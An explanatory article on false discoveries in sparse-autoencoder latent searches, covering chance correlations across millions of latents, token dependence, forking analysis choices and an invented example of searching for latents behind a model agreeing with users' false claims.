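# Multiple comparisons and false discoveries in searches through millions of dictionary latents

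## What a search through dictionary latents involves

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite a large language model's internal activity in a more readable form. That activity consists of long lists of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. The autoencoder converts them into a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a small fraction are active at any moment. Many latents are active on something a person can name, such as a city, a grammatical construction or a bug in code. A researcher who wants to know what happens inside a model when it refuses a request can therefore search the latents for those that are active when it refuses.

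A dictionary, the full set of latents, can contain millions of entries, and anyone who checks that many against one behaviour will find some that match it by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compares it to the situation in genomics and neuroscience, where researchers routinely test thousands of variables. A latent can also match a behaviour reliably, but for a different reason than the one the researcher gives.

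### The sparse autoencoder

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of open dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, covers models whose vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries.

A single entry in an activation vector is often high in unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from this hypothesis in *Scaling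 Monosemanticity*, when they trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing, and it does so in two stages. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation:

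$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe two newer ways to get the same sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the others, while a JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold and zeroes activations below it. They write "latent" where many papers write "feature" because "feature" can mean a concept that the language model itself uses, and it is an open question whether a unit of the dictionary corresponds to one.

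The dictionary has to be larger than the activation vector because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, there are more concepts than the vector has entries. But with enough latents and no sparsity constraint, an autoencoder could copy its input to its output. The constraint forces it to reconstruct each vector from a few latents, and researchers hope that this makes each latent specific to one thing. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstructed vectors explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals. A search through the latents cannot find whatever falls in the unexplained part.

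Dictionaries vary in size by a factor of a thousand. Enkhbayar used a small open one for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. It has 32,768 latents for a vector of 512 entries, or 64 per entry. The dictionaries in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) have 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and Gemma Scope 2, Google's open release for its Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries with up to a million. Anthropic's largest in 2024 had 33,554,432. The largest sparse autoencoder documented since then seems to be one for GPT-4 with 16 million.

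The number of latents that a search goes through can differ from a dictionary's advertised size. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning never active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that could match anything. But a dictionary usually covers a single layer, so a search over several layers goes through several dictionaries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, which is modest by current standards, but with one at each of 26 layers the total is 425,984. The millions in the title of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), are also a total over many dictionaries. Those for the smallest model have at most about 65,000 latents each, but there is one at each of three places in all 28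 layers, which makes 5.5 million.

### From prompts to a ranked list

In a hypothetical search, a team has a chat model that sometimes goes along with users who are wrong. For example, a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model agrees. The team has a dictionary of one million latents for a middle layer of the model, and it wants to find the latents that mark the target behaviour, which is agreeing with a user's false claim.

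The invented team first collects 50 conversations with the behaviour, in which the model agrees with a false claim, and 50 without it, in which the model corrects one. The team reads all 100 replies to sort them. To identify refusals, He and colleagues instead used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply that contained one. This rule is fast and repeatable, but it also counts replies that apologise and then help.

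Conversations without the behaviour matter as much as conversations with it. He and colleagues looked for refusal latents with a single example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer system and the model declines. They kept the activations on the tokens of the reply and chose candidates by how often and how strongly each latent was active. A latent that is active in any polite English reply would score well on both measures, so the search depended heavily on the next step, adding the candidates' directions to the model's activations to see whether the model would start refusing.

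Next the team runs every conversation through the model, records the activation vectors at the chosen layer and passes them through the encoder. The encoder outputs one number per latent per token. With a million latents, a 300-token reply yields 300 million numbers, nearly all of them zero.

Agreement is a property of the whole reply, so the team must pool these numbers over tokens until each latent has one value per conversation. It could take the maximum, which catches a latent that is active once, on a telling word, or the mean, which favours latents that stay active throughout. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, instead pooled before training the dictionary. They averaged the model's activations over a whole turn and trained a dictionary on the averages. In one test transcript, the assistant gives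 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The most active latents of an ordinary dictionary related to digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the averaged one related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

However, averaging loses detail. Der and colleagues asked a language model to identify the right turn out of ten from its active latents. The model succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged dictionary and 95% with the ordinary one. But it preferred the averaged latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. Der and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The invented team keeps its ordinary dictionary and averages over the tokens of the reply.

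### Scoring the latents

Each latent now has 100 values, 50 from each group, and the team needs to score how well these values separate the groups. Four measures are common.

The difference of means is the average activation in the agreeing conversations minus the average in the correcting ones. It is simple, but some latents have large activations everywhere, and a small relative change in one of those can outweigh a complete change in a weaker latent. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the spread of values within the groups:

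$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{a}_{\text{correct}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from its own group's average. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the activation follows a label that is 1 for agreeing conversations and 0 for correcting ones. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the latent is more active in a randomly drawn agreeing conversation than in a randomly drawn correcting one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

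The measures sometimes rank latents differently. Suppose latent A is active in every reply, with an average activation of 5.9 when the model agrees and 5.0 when it corrects, and a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Latent B has an activation of 1 in ten of the agreeing replies and is inactive in the other 90 conversations.

| Measure (invented data) | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.9 | 0.2 |
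| Cohen's d | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| AUC (for A, assuming bell-shaped values) | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Latent A scores higher on two measures and latent B on the other two. AUC penalizes B because B is inactive in most conversations, and any two conversations where it is inactive are tied. This is common in a sparse dictionary, where latents are usually inactive. The choice of score, like the choice of pooling, therefore partly determines which latents the team examines, and it is one of the forking paths in an analysis.

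### Reading the top of the list

The team ranks the million latents by Cohen's d and starts reading the texts that activate them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers interpret a latent by finding the inputs on which it is most active, or by intervening on the model with the latent's direction. Reading inputs takes less work than intervening. For each latent they presented, including the well-known Golden Gate Bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the 20 texts with the strongest activation.

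A person or, increasingly, a language model uses such examples to write a label, a short description of what the latent seems to respond to. Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual latents in many open dictionaries, labels latent 26452 in a Pythia-70M dictionary "instances of the word 'large' or its variations". GPT-4o mini wrote that label, and the page shows no score for how well it fits. Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels by having Claude 3 Opus grade passages from 0, where the label was irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it matched the text cleanly.

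In the invented case, latent B is near the top of the list, and all ten of its replies open with some version of "You're absolutely right". The team labels it "agreeing with a false claim". The replies fit the label "enthusiastic opening phrase" equally well, and the ranking provides no evidence for one label over the other.

The team's search is open-ended. It ranks all the latents, and the team forms its hypothesis from the results, so nobody needed to think of enthusiastic openings beforehand. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", argues for using dictionaries this way. Der and colleagues describe something similar at Anthropic, where researchers typically start from a transcript that worries them and look at which latents are active in it. A targeted search, such as He and colleagues' search for refusal latents, starts from a named concept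 and looks for latents that represent it. The invented team could have run a targeted search by deciding in advance that flattery was the likely cause, writing some flattering and some neutral sentences, and looking for latents that separate them.

### Chance and the size of an effect

Whichever search the team runs, it will want to know whether a score could be due to chance. The usual test starts by assuming that it is. For latent B, this null hypothesis is that B has no association with agreement, so the conversations in which B is active are distributed randomly between the two groups. A latent for which the null hypothesis is true is called a null latent. If the team reports that a null latent marks agreement, that finding is a false positive.

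A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. Latent B is active in ten of the 100 conversations. If those ten were drawn at random, the first would be an agreeing conversation with probability 50/100, the next with probability 49/99, and so on down to 41/91. Multiplying these probabilities gives B's p-value, about 0.0006. Researchers often fix a threshold beforehand, commonly 0.05, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below it.

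The p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the amount of data. An effect size, such as any of the four scores in the table, measures only the strength. Latent A, with a d of 0.60 over 100 conversations, has a p-value of about 0.003. A latent with a d of 0.06 over 10,000 conversations would have about the same p-value, although its activations in the two groups would overlap almost completely. A team with plenty of data therefore has to look at both the p-value and the effect size, since a latent with a tiny p-value may hardly distinguish agreement from correction.

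The 0.0006 measures how surprising the data would be if latent B were null, so it isn't the chance that B is null. The calculation also assumed that the team had picked B before looking at any data, but B came from near the top of a list of a million latents.

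## How many latents match a behaviour by chance

Latent B's p-value of 0.0006 means that a null latent would score at least as well as B about six times in 10,000, so up to 600 in a million null latents would do so. Latent A's p-value was about 0.003, so some 3,000 would score at least as well as A. The team should therefore expect to find results like these even if no latent in the dictionary had any connection with agreement.

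The same multiplication works for any threshold. A null latent has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so about 50,000 of a million null latents pass that threshold, and about 1,000 pass a threshold of 0.001. If the latents are independent of each other, the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is practically 100% in both cases. (The same effect once produced apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon.)

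A real dictionary presumably also contains latents that are related to the behaviour, but the null latents vastly outnumber them. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses dictionaries to look for differences between groups of texts, such as the answers that two groups of people give in an economic survey. He imagines testing about 10,000 latents, of which 100 really differ between the groups. At a threshold of 0.05, the test finds all 100 in the best case, along with 495 of the 9,900 others, so 83% of the 595 discoveries are false.

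If 100 latents in a million really matched the behaviour, 99.8% of the discoveries would be false. A threshold of 0.001 would still leave 91% false, even if all 100 passed it. The standard corrections, Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

### The strongest chance match

In practice, a team looks at the top-ranked latents and ignores most of the others that pass a threshold, so it needs to know how strong the best match is likely to be by chance alone.

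The correlation between a null latent and the agreement label is zero on average, but it varies from sample to sample. With $n$ conversations, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 0.1 for the team's 100. A normally distributed quantity is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean about once in a million draws, so the highest correlation among a million null latents should be somewhat less than 0.5.

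*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of a chance correlation $r$ between two independent, bell-shaped variables:

$$r^2 \sim \text{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)$$

The formula still holds when the agreement label is either 0 or 1, if the latents' activations are bell-shaped. For a million independent null latents, the formula gives a largest correlation of about 0.46 with 100 conversations and about 0.15 with 1,000. If the team also counts latents that are less active when the model agrees, these figures rise to 0.47 and 0.16. Latents A and B have correlations of 0.29 and 0.33, well below the largest correlation expected by chance in 100 conversations.

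A rougher formula shows how the number of latents $m$ and the number of conversations $n$ enter:

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

The approximation is too high in small samples (0.53 instead of 0.46 here), but it shows that the best chance correlation depends on the number of latents only through its logarithm. Over 100 conversations, increasing the number of latents from one million to the 34 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary raises this correlation from 0.46 to about 0.52. Using 1,000 conversations instead of 100 cuts it to a third.

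If a team fits a classifier to the four latents that together best predict agreement, four null latents can do much better than one. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the correlation that the best combination of $s$ out of $m$ null variables reaches in $n$ samples. If the variables are independent, $n$ times the square of this correlation behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest of $m$ squared draws from a standard normal distribution. For the best four of a million null latents and 1,000 conversations, the correlation is roughly 0.3, about twice the figure for a single latent.

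An analysis of gene activity in 90 people illustrates the problem. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements, and their combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of the target gene. The right comparison for this result is the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements, which would also fit well.

### Small sets and rare latents

Most latents in a sparse dictionary are inactive on most prompts, so the distribution of their activations is far from bell-shaped. For these latents, it is easier to count the prompts on which each one is active at all.

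Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts that show the target behaviour and ten that don't, and looks for latents that are active on all of the first ten and none of the others. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten prompts out of 20, so a null latent that is active on exactly ten has a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among a million such latents, the expected number that do so is about 5.4. With 20 prompts in each group, and latents active on exactly 20 of the 40, the expected number falls below 0.00001.

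However, few latents are active on half of all prompts. If a null latent is active on exactly three of the 20 prompts, there is a 10.5% chance that all three are target prompts. A researcher who looks for latents that are active "only when the behaviour occurs" will therefore select about one in ten of these null latents.

| Target + other prompts | Prompts where the latent is active | Chance that all of these are target prompts | Expected matches per million such null latents |
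|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 5.4 |
| 20 + 20 | 20 | 1 in 138 billion | 0.000007 |
| 10 + 10 | 3 | 10.5% | 105,000 |
| 20 + 20 | 6 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 40 + 40 | 12 | 0.009% | 93 |
| 50 + 50 | 10 (latent B) | 0.06% | 590 |
| 100 + 100 | 20 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

The evidence for a latent of this kind comes mainly from the prompts where it is active. Each of these prompts cuts the probability of a perfect match by half or slightly more. Since $2^{20}$ is about a million, a latent in a dictionary of a million must be active on about 20 prompts, all of them target prompts, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Latent B is active on ten. If the team doubled its conversations and B showed the same pattern, the expected number of null latents that match the behaviour equally well would drop from about 590 to 0.3.

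### Latents that drop out

These counts assume that any of the million latents could match, but a latent that is never active on the team's prompts cannot. Some latents are dead, meaning that they are not active on any text. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, about 2% of latents were dead at one million latents and 35% at four million.

Many more are inactive because the prompts contain nothing they respond to. Fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so 20 prompts of ten tokens each would activate at most about 60,000 different latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each prompt with an altered version and scores only the latents whose activation differs between the two. That leaves 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example, at most about 7% of the 425,984 in its dictionaries.

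Carlson recommends dropping latents that are never active in the sample before testing the rest. This is usually harmless, because a team can see which latents are inactive without knowing which prompts show the behaviour. Enkhbayar went further and kept only the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation. This removes 98% of the tests, but he acknowledges that it may also remove latents that are important on the rare occasions they are active.

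Dropping nine tenths of the million latents still leaves about 5,000 null latents that pass a significance threshold of 0.05, and it lowers the highest chance correlation over 100 conversations only from 0.46 to 0.42.

### Latents that move together

The calculations also treat each latent as a separate draw, but latents are often near-copies of each other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes how a dictionary may split one property of the model across several latents, or absorb it into a more specific one. It notes that two latents can count as the same by one standard, such as their directions, but not by another, such as their effects on the output. In an extreme case, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that a cluster of very rarely active latents in a small model's dictionary were "all the same feature".

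Near-copies also appear when a team searches dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2. Many latents in the larger dictionary point in almost the same direction as a latent in the smaller one, and one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The larger dictionary also has 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one. If the same hit appears in both dictionaries, the team may have found one chance match twice.

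Near-copies among the latents leave the expected number of chance matches unchanged but make the actual number much more variable. In the search with ten target prompts and ten others, suppose the million null latents consist of 100,000 groups of ten identical copies. The search still returns 5.4 perfect matches on average, but it finds none 58% of the time and at least ten the rest of the time. With a million independent latents, it would find none less than 1% of the time. Ten latents at the top of a list that are all active on the same texts may therefore reflect a single coincidence, even though they look like strong confirmation of each other.

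The false discovery proportion is the share of false positives among the discoveries of one search, and the false discovery rate is the average of that share over many hypothetical searches. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) proves that, under conditions it describes as mild, dependence among the tests makes the share vary more from search to search. A procedure with a false discovery rate of 10% can therefore produce few false positives in most searches and many in an occasional one. *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* (2009) points out that it helps to know the probability of at least $k$ false discoveries as well as the average.

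The strongest chance match is less sensitive to correlation between latents. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, once with all of them independent and once with 500 of them strongly correlated (at 0.8), and the distribution of the largest chance correlation changed little. This is because the largest chance correlation depends on the logarithm of the number of distinct latents, and even if every latent in the team's dictionary had nine copies, the search would still contain 100,000 distinct ones.

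Geneticists have the same difficulty with neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together. In such cases, *Doublethink* (2023) concludes that something in the cluster is associated with the outcome, without counting each variant as a discovery. A team with ten similar latents at the top of its list could likewise report one finding about the group.

### Tokens are not independent observations

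The largest miscount comes from counting each token as a separate observation, which turns the team's 100 conversations, at 300 tokens per reply, into 30,000 observations.

Suppose one of the 50 agreeing conversations is about cooking, and a latent for cooking is active on all 300 tokens of that conversation's reply and nowhere else. If the tokens were independent, the probability that all 300 would fall on the agreeing side by chance would be less than 1 in $10^{90}$. But the tokens all come from one conversation, which was equally likely to be on either side, so the real probability is one half.

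Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such grouped data contain. If there are $N$ tokens in total and $m$ per conversation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a latent's activations on two tokens from the same conversation, the effective sample size is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$, the effective sample size is 30,000, the number of tokens. It falls to 971 with $\rho = 0.1$ and to 100, the number of conversations, with $\rho = 1$. A latent for a topic or a tone of voice will have a high $\rho$ and a latent for a comma a low one, but the team doesn't know the value in advance for a million latents. It's therefore safer to pool the activations into one value per conversation, as the team did, and use the number of conversations as the sample size. Carlson does the same with survey answers, recording only whether a latent was active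 anywhere in a person's text. A team that used the number of tokens would expect chance correlations of up to about 0.03, but for some latents they reach 0.46.

Prompts can also depend on each other. A researcher who needs 1,000 prompts may write ten templates and make 100 prompts from each by changing the name or place. A latent that responds to the wording of one template will then be active on all 100 of its prompts, so the effective sample size may be closer to ten than to 1,000. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and they assume that different groups of prompts are independent when they calculate statistical intervals. They mention clustering by template as a way to relax that assumption.

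### What more prompts can do

Using more conversations weakens the correlations that null latents show by chance, but it doesn't reduce the number that pass a fixed p-value threshold. At 0.05, about 50,000 out of a million null latents pass, whether the team uses 100 conversations or 10,000. With 100 conversations, chance correlations reach 0.46, so the team can't distinguish a latent with a true correlation of 0.3 from the chance matches. With 1,000 conversations, chance correlations reach only about 0.15, well below that of the real latent. The team can then require a much smaller p-value, or a larger effect, and still detect it.

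In Carlson's analysis, the smallest effect that a search can reliably detect is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln m / n}$, for $m$ latents and $n$ texts. Detecting an effect of the same size among 34 million latents instead of one million therefore takes only about 25% more texts.

Prompts are usually easy to produce. A geneticist who wants a larger sample has to recruit more patients, but a team that studies a language model can have another model write thousands of prompts and run them in an afternoon. Chance matches are therefore one of the easier problems in a dictionary search, at least for common behaviours. More data can be hard to collect if the model agrees with a false claim only once in 10,000 conversations, or if someone has to read and sort every reply.

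But a larger sample also gives small p-values to weak associations, and few latents are likely to have exactly zero correlation with agreement. If the agreeing replies are slightly shorter on average, or mention geography slightly more often, any latent related to length or geography has a real association with agreement.

### Three kinds of error

A latent at the top of the list can mislead the team in three ways. Its association with the behaviour may be due to chance. The association may be real, but the label may give the wrong reason for it. Or the association may be real and the label correct, but the latent may play no part in producing the behaviour.

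In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) compare a chance association to seeing two strangers who look alike in a big city, and a real but unintended one to bumping into someone you know there. They found real but unintended associations in gene data from prostate cancer patients. When they shuffled the data, which destroys every real association and leaves only chance ones, the strongest correlations became noticeably weaker.

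Latent B may well respond to something that only tends to accompany the behaviour. If it responds to the opening "You're absolutely right" rather than to the false claim, and the model tends to open that way when it agrees with one, the association will hold up whether the team tests 1,000 conversations or 100,000, and the team will become increasingly confident in the wrong label. Both explanations predict the same result on all of these prompts, so the team needs a different kind, such as one where the user is right and the model agrees enthusiastically. Even latents in well-known papers have this problem. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the latent labelled "code error" in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is active on many things that aren't code errors.

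No number of prompts of either kind can show that a latent helps produce the behaviour. The team averages activations over the whole reply, so a latent that activates only after the model has written "You're absolutely right" can get a high score. It may correctly track that the model has agreed, but it activates too late to have caused those words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the general rule that a causal claim requires changing the latent and measuring the effect on the model.

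Guo and colleagues show why more data can't replace this step. In their simplest example, two parts of a model's activation always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first part then predicts the output perfectly in a sample of any size, but changing it alone has no effect. More generally, they prove that if an intervention pushes activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, activations and outputs recorded on those prompts cannot determine the size or sign of its effect.

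In the Turkish example, they ranked each latent by a statistical measure of its importance for predicting the answer. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The example shows that a top-ranked latent can have almost no effect on the answer, but not how often rankings fail this badly, because they chose it afterwards as an illustration.

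*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) checks separately for each of the three errors, although its model analyses particle physics data instead of text. It tests whether a latent is associated with a concept, then whether it is selective for that concept, and only then whether it matters causally. A latent passes the last check only if intervening on it has a sufficiently large effect that is specific to the concept and larger than the effect of the same intervention on matched control latents.

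## Choices that multiply the search, and what to fix in advance

The counts of chance matches so far apply only if the team analysed its conversations in one way. The team could just as reasonably have used another layer, or each latent's maximum activation instead of the mean, and might have done so if the first ranking had looked unpromising. Each alternative gives null latents another chance to reach the top of the list.

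### How a single analysis can mislead

A team can exploit such alternatives by trying them all and reporting the best, but it can have the same multiple-comparisons problem after running only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) made this argument in *The garden of forking paths* about psychology, where researchers suspected of fishing for significant results often replied, truthfully, that they had run a single test.

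A p-value is defined over all the data that chance could have produced, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with different data. Gelman and Loken write a test as a function $T$ of the data $y$ and the analysis choices $\phi$, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researchers fix the choices in advance, the test is $T(y; \phi)$ and they can interpret its p-value in the usual way. If they make the choices that seem sensible after looking at the data, the test is $T(y; \phi(y))$. They still compute only one test, but different data could have led them to another.

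Suppose the team cares about one latent, which is null. It plots the latent's mean and maximum activations in the two groups of conversations, sees a clearer gap for the maximum, and tests only that. It will get a false positive whenever either measure would have given one, just as if it had run both tests and reported the better result. With a threshold of 0.05, this would happen 9.75% of the time if the two measures were independent. Because the mean and maximum are related, the real figure is between 5% and 9.75%.

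One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. In the same year and journal, another group compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them but object that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and the data can determine which of them a researcher tests without the researcher noticing any choice.

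In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Gelman adds that preparing the data involves the same kind of forking choices. The invented team had to sort 100 replies, some of which presumably agreed with the user only half-heartedly. If the team decides how to handle those replies after seeing which latents are active on them, that decision is also part of $\phi(y)$.

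### The cost of undisclosed flexibility

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much such freedom raises the false positive rate. They simulated experiments with 20 observations in each of two groups and no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05. A researcher with two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, who can report either one or their average gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. Three independent tests would give 14.3%, so the correlation between the tests removes only part of the increase above 5%.

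Their simulated researcher could also add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, control for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options available, the false positive rate was 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would produce.

In an experiment to show that this can happen with real people, 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

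The freedom to add data is a particular concern in a latent search because new conversations are so easy to get. Suppose a researcher starts with ten observations per group, tests after every additional one, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This procedure produces a false positive 22% of the time. More conversations protect against chance matches, but only if the team decides how many it wants before it looks at the results.

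Simmons and colleagues mainly recommend disclosure. They ask researchers to state the rule for ending data collection, list every variable and condition, and report the result with any excluded observations put back in.

### Counting the forks in a latent search

The team's alternatives might look like this:

| Choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Layer | Four layers near the middle of the model |
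| Dictionary width | 250,000, 500,000 or one million latents |
| Pooling over tokens | Mean, maximum, or share of tokens on which the latent is active |
| Score | Difference of means, Cohen's d or AUC |
| Prompt set | False claims about geography, or false claims about any subject |
| Threshold | A p-value, a minimum effect, or the top 20 |
| Label | "Agreeing with a false claim", "flattery", "enthusiastic opening phrase" and so on |

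The first five rows alone allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations of choices for testing whether a latent is associated with agreement. Layer and width determine which of 12 dictionaries is searched, and the other three choices give 18 ways to score each latent in it.

For a team interested in a single concept, with one matching latent in each dictionary, running 216 tests at the 0.05 level would make at least one false positive practically certain if the tests were independent. Some of the scores, such as the difference of means and Cohen's d, are closely related, so the true probability is lower, but the team can't say by how much unless it runs the alternatives.

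The same choices do less damage to a search through a whole dictionary than to a test of one latent. The 12 dictionaries contain seven million latents and produce 126 million scores. Even if each score were an independent correlation over 100 conversations, the strongest chance match would rise only from 0.46 to about 0.54. A search through a million latents already needs a strict threshold, which a test of one latent usually doesn't have, and searching 126 times as many scores requires a moderately stricter one.

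### How much the choices change the results

Research on automatic labelling provides some evidence of how much such choices change real results. A language model writes a label for a latent, and a second model usually then uses the label to predict where the latent is active in other texts. Labels that lead to better predictions score higher. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents at a time from dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts from it, the model that wrote the label, and the label's wording.

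In one common score, the second model predicts the activation on every token. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in this score, while the type of dictionary accounted for less than 7%, even though researchers often use such scores to compare types of dictionary. Rewording a label made little difference to the score.

The draw also determined which latents ranked highest. Two random lists of ten out of 250 latents would share 0.4 latents on average. For three of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, the top ten latents from two different draws overlapped about that much or less. Perhaps many of the latents have labels of similar quality, so small disturbances reorder them, but then there was little reason to single out the top ten. Average scores don't show this instability. Across four collections of text, the mean of the most stable score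 stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia-160M, although the scores of individual latents were inconsistent.

The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a latent may really have a clearer meaning in encyclopedia articles than in computer code. But the top ten also overlapped less than expected by chance between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is implausible. If the invented team plans to keep the candidates with the best label scores, it should at least score each label on several draws.

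Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability in the search for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. They got many different circuits for this task when they changed the sample of prompts, the way of averaging over prompts, the intervention, the formula for estimating its effect and the rule for discarding weak connections. No method gave consistently similar circuits.

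Approximate formulas cause only part of this variation. On another task, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact causal effect of every connection, and the effects still varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. A team that fixes all its choices can therefore still get a different result from a new sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They studied connections between model components, so latents may be more or less unstable. But the team could easily resample its 100 conversations a hundred times and count how often latent B stays in the top 20.

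The largest count of alternative designs comes from a study of language models. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the models, system prompts, questions and rules for outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented their agreement as a test of robustness.

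### Open-ended and targeted searches

In an open-ended search, the team at least knows how many latents it ranked. If it fixed the analysis beforehand, it can keep chance matches rare by setting a threshold strict enough for a million tests.

The possible explanations for the winning latent are much harder to count. Latent B's replies fit both "agreeing with a false claim" and "enthusiastic opening phrase", and a different winner would have led to other explanations. If a latent for place names had come first, the team might have concluded that the model agrees with false claims when its knowledge of geography is weak. If a latent for short replies had come first, they might have concluded that the model agrees when it puts less work into an answer. Either would have sounded like a discovery, and a correction for a million latents doesn't cover the choice between these explanations.

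A targeted search leaves less room for such choices. If the team decides in advance that flattery is the likely cause, it can't count a latent for place names as a success. It may also test only a few latents, so there seems to be little need to correct for multiple comparisons.

But the team has to turn the idea of flattery into prompts. Suppose it writes some flattering and some neutral sentences, finds a latent that separates them, and discovers that this latent has no association with agreement. It may decide that the sentences were too crude and write better ones. It may also look at latents for compliments, deference, eagerness or warmth, each of which is close enough to flattery to support the hypothesis. Four sets of sentences and five latents make 20 tries. If the tries are independent and none of the latents is related to agreement, the probability of at least one p-value below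 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

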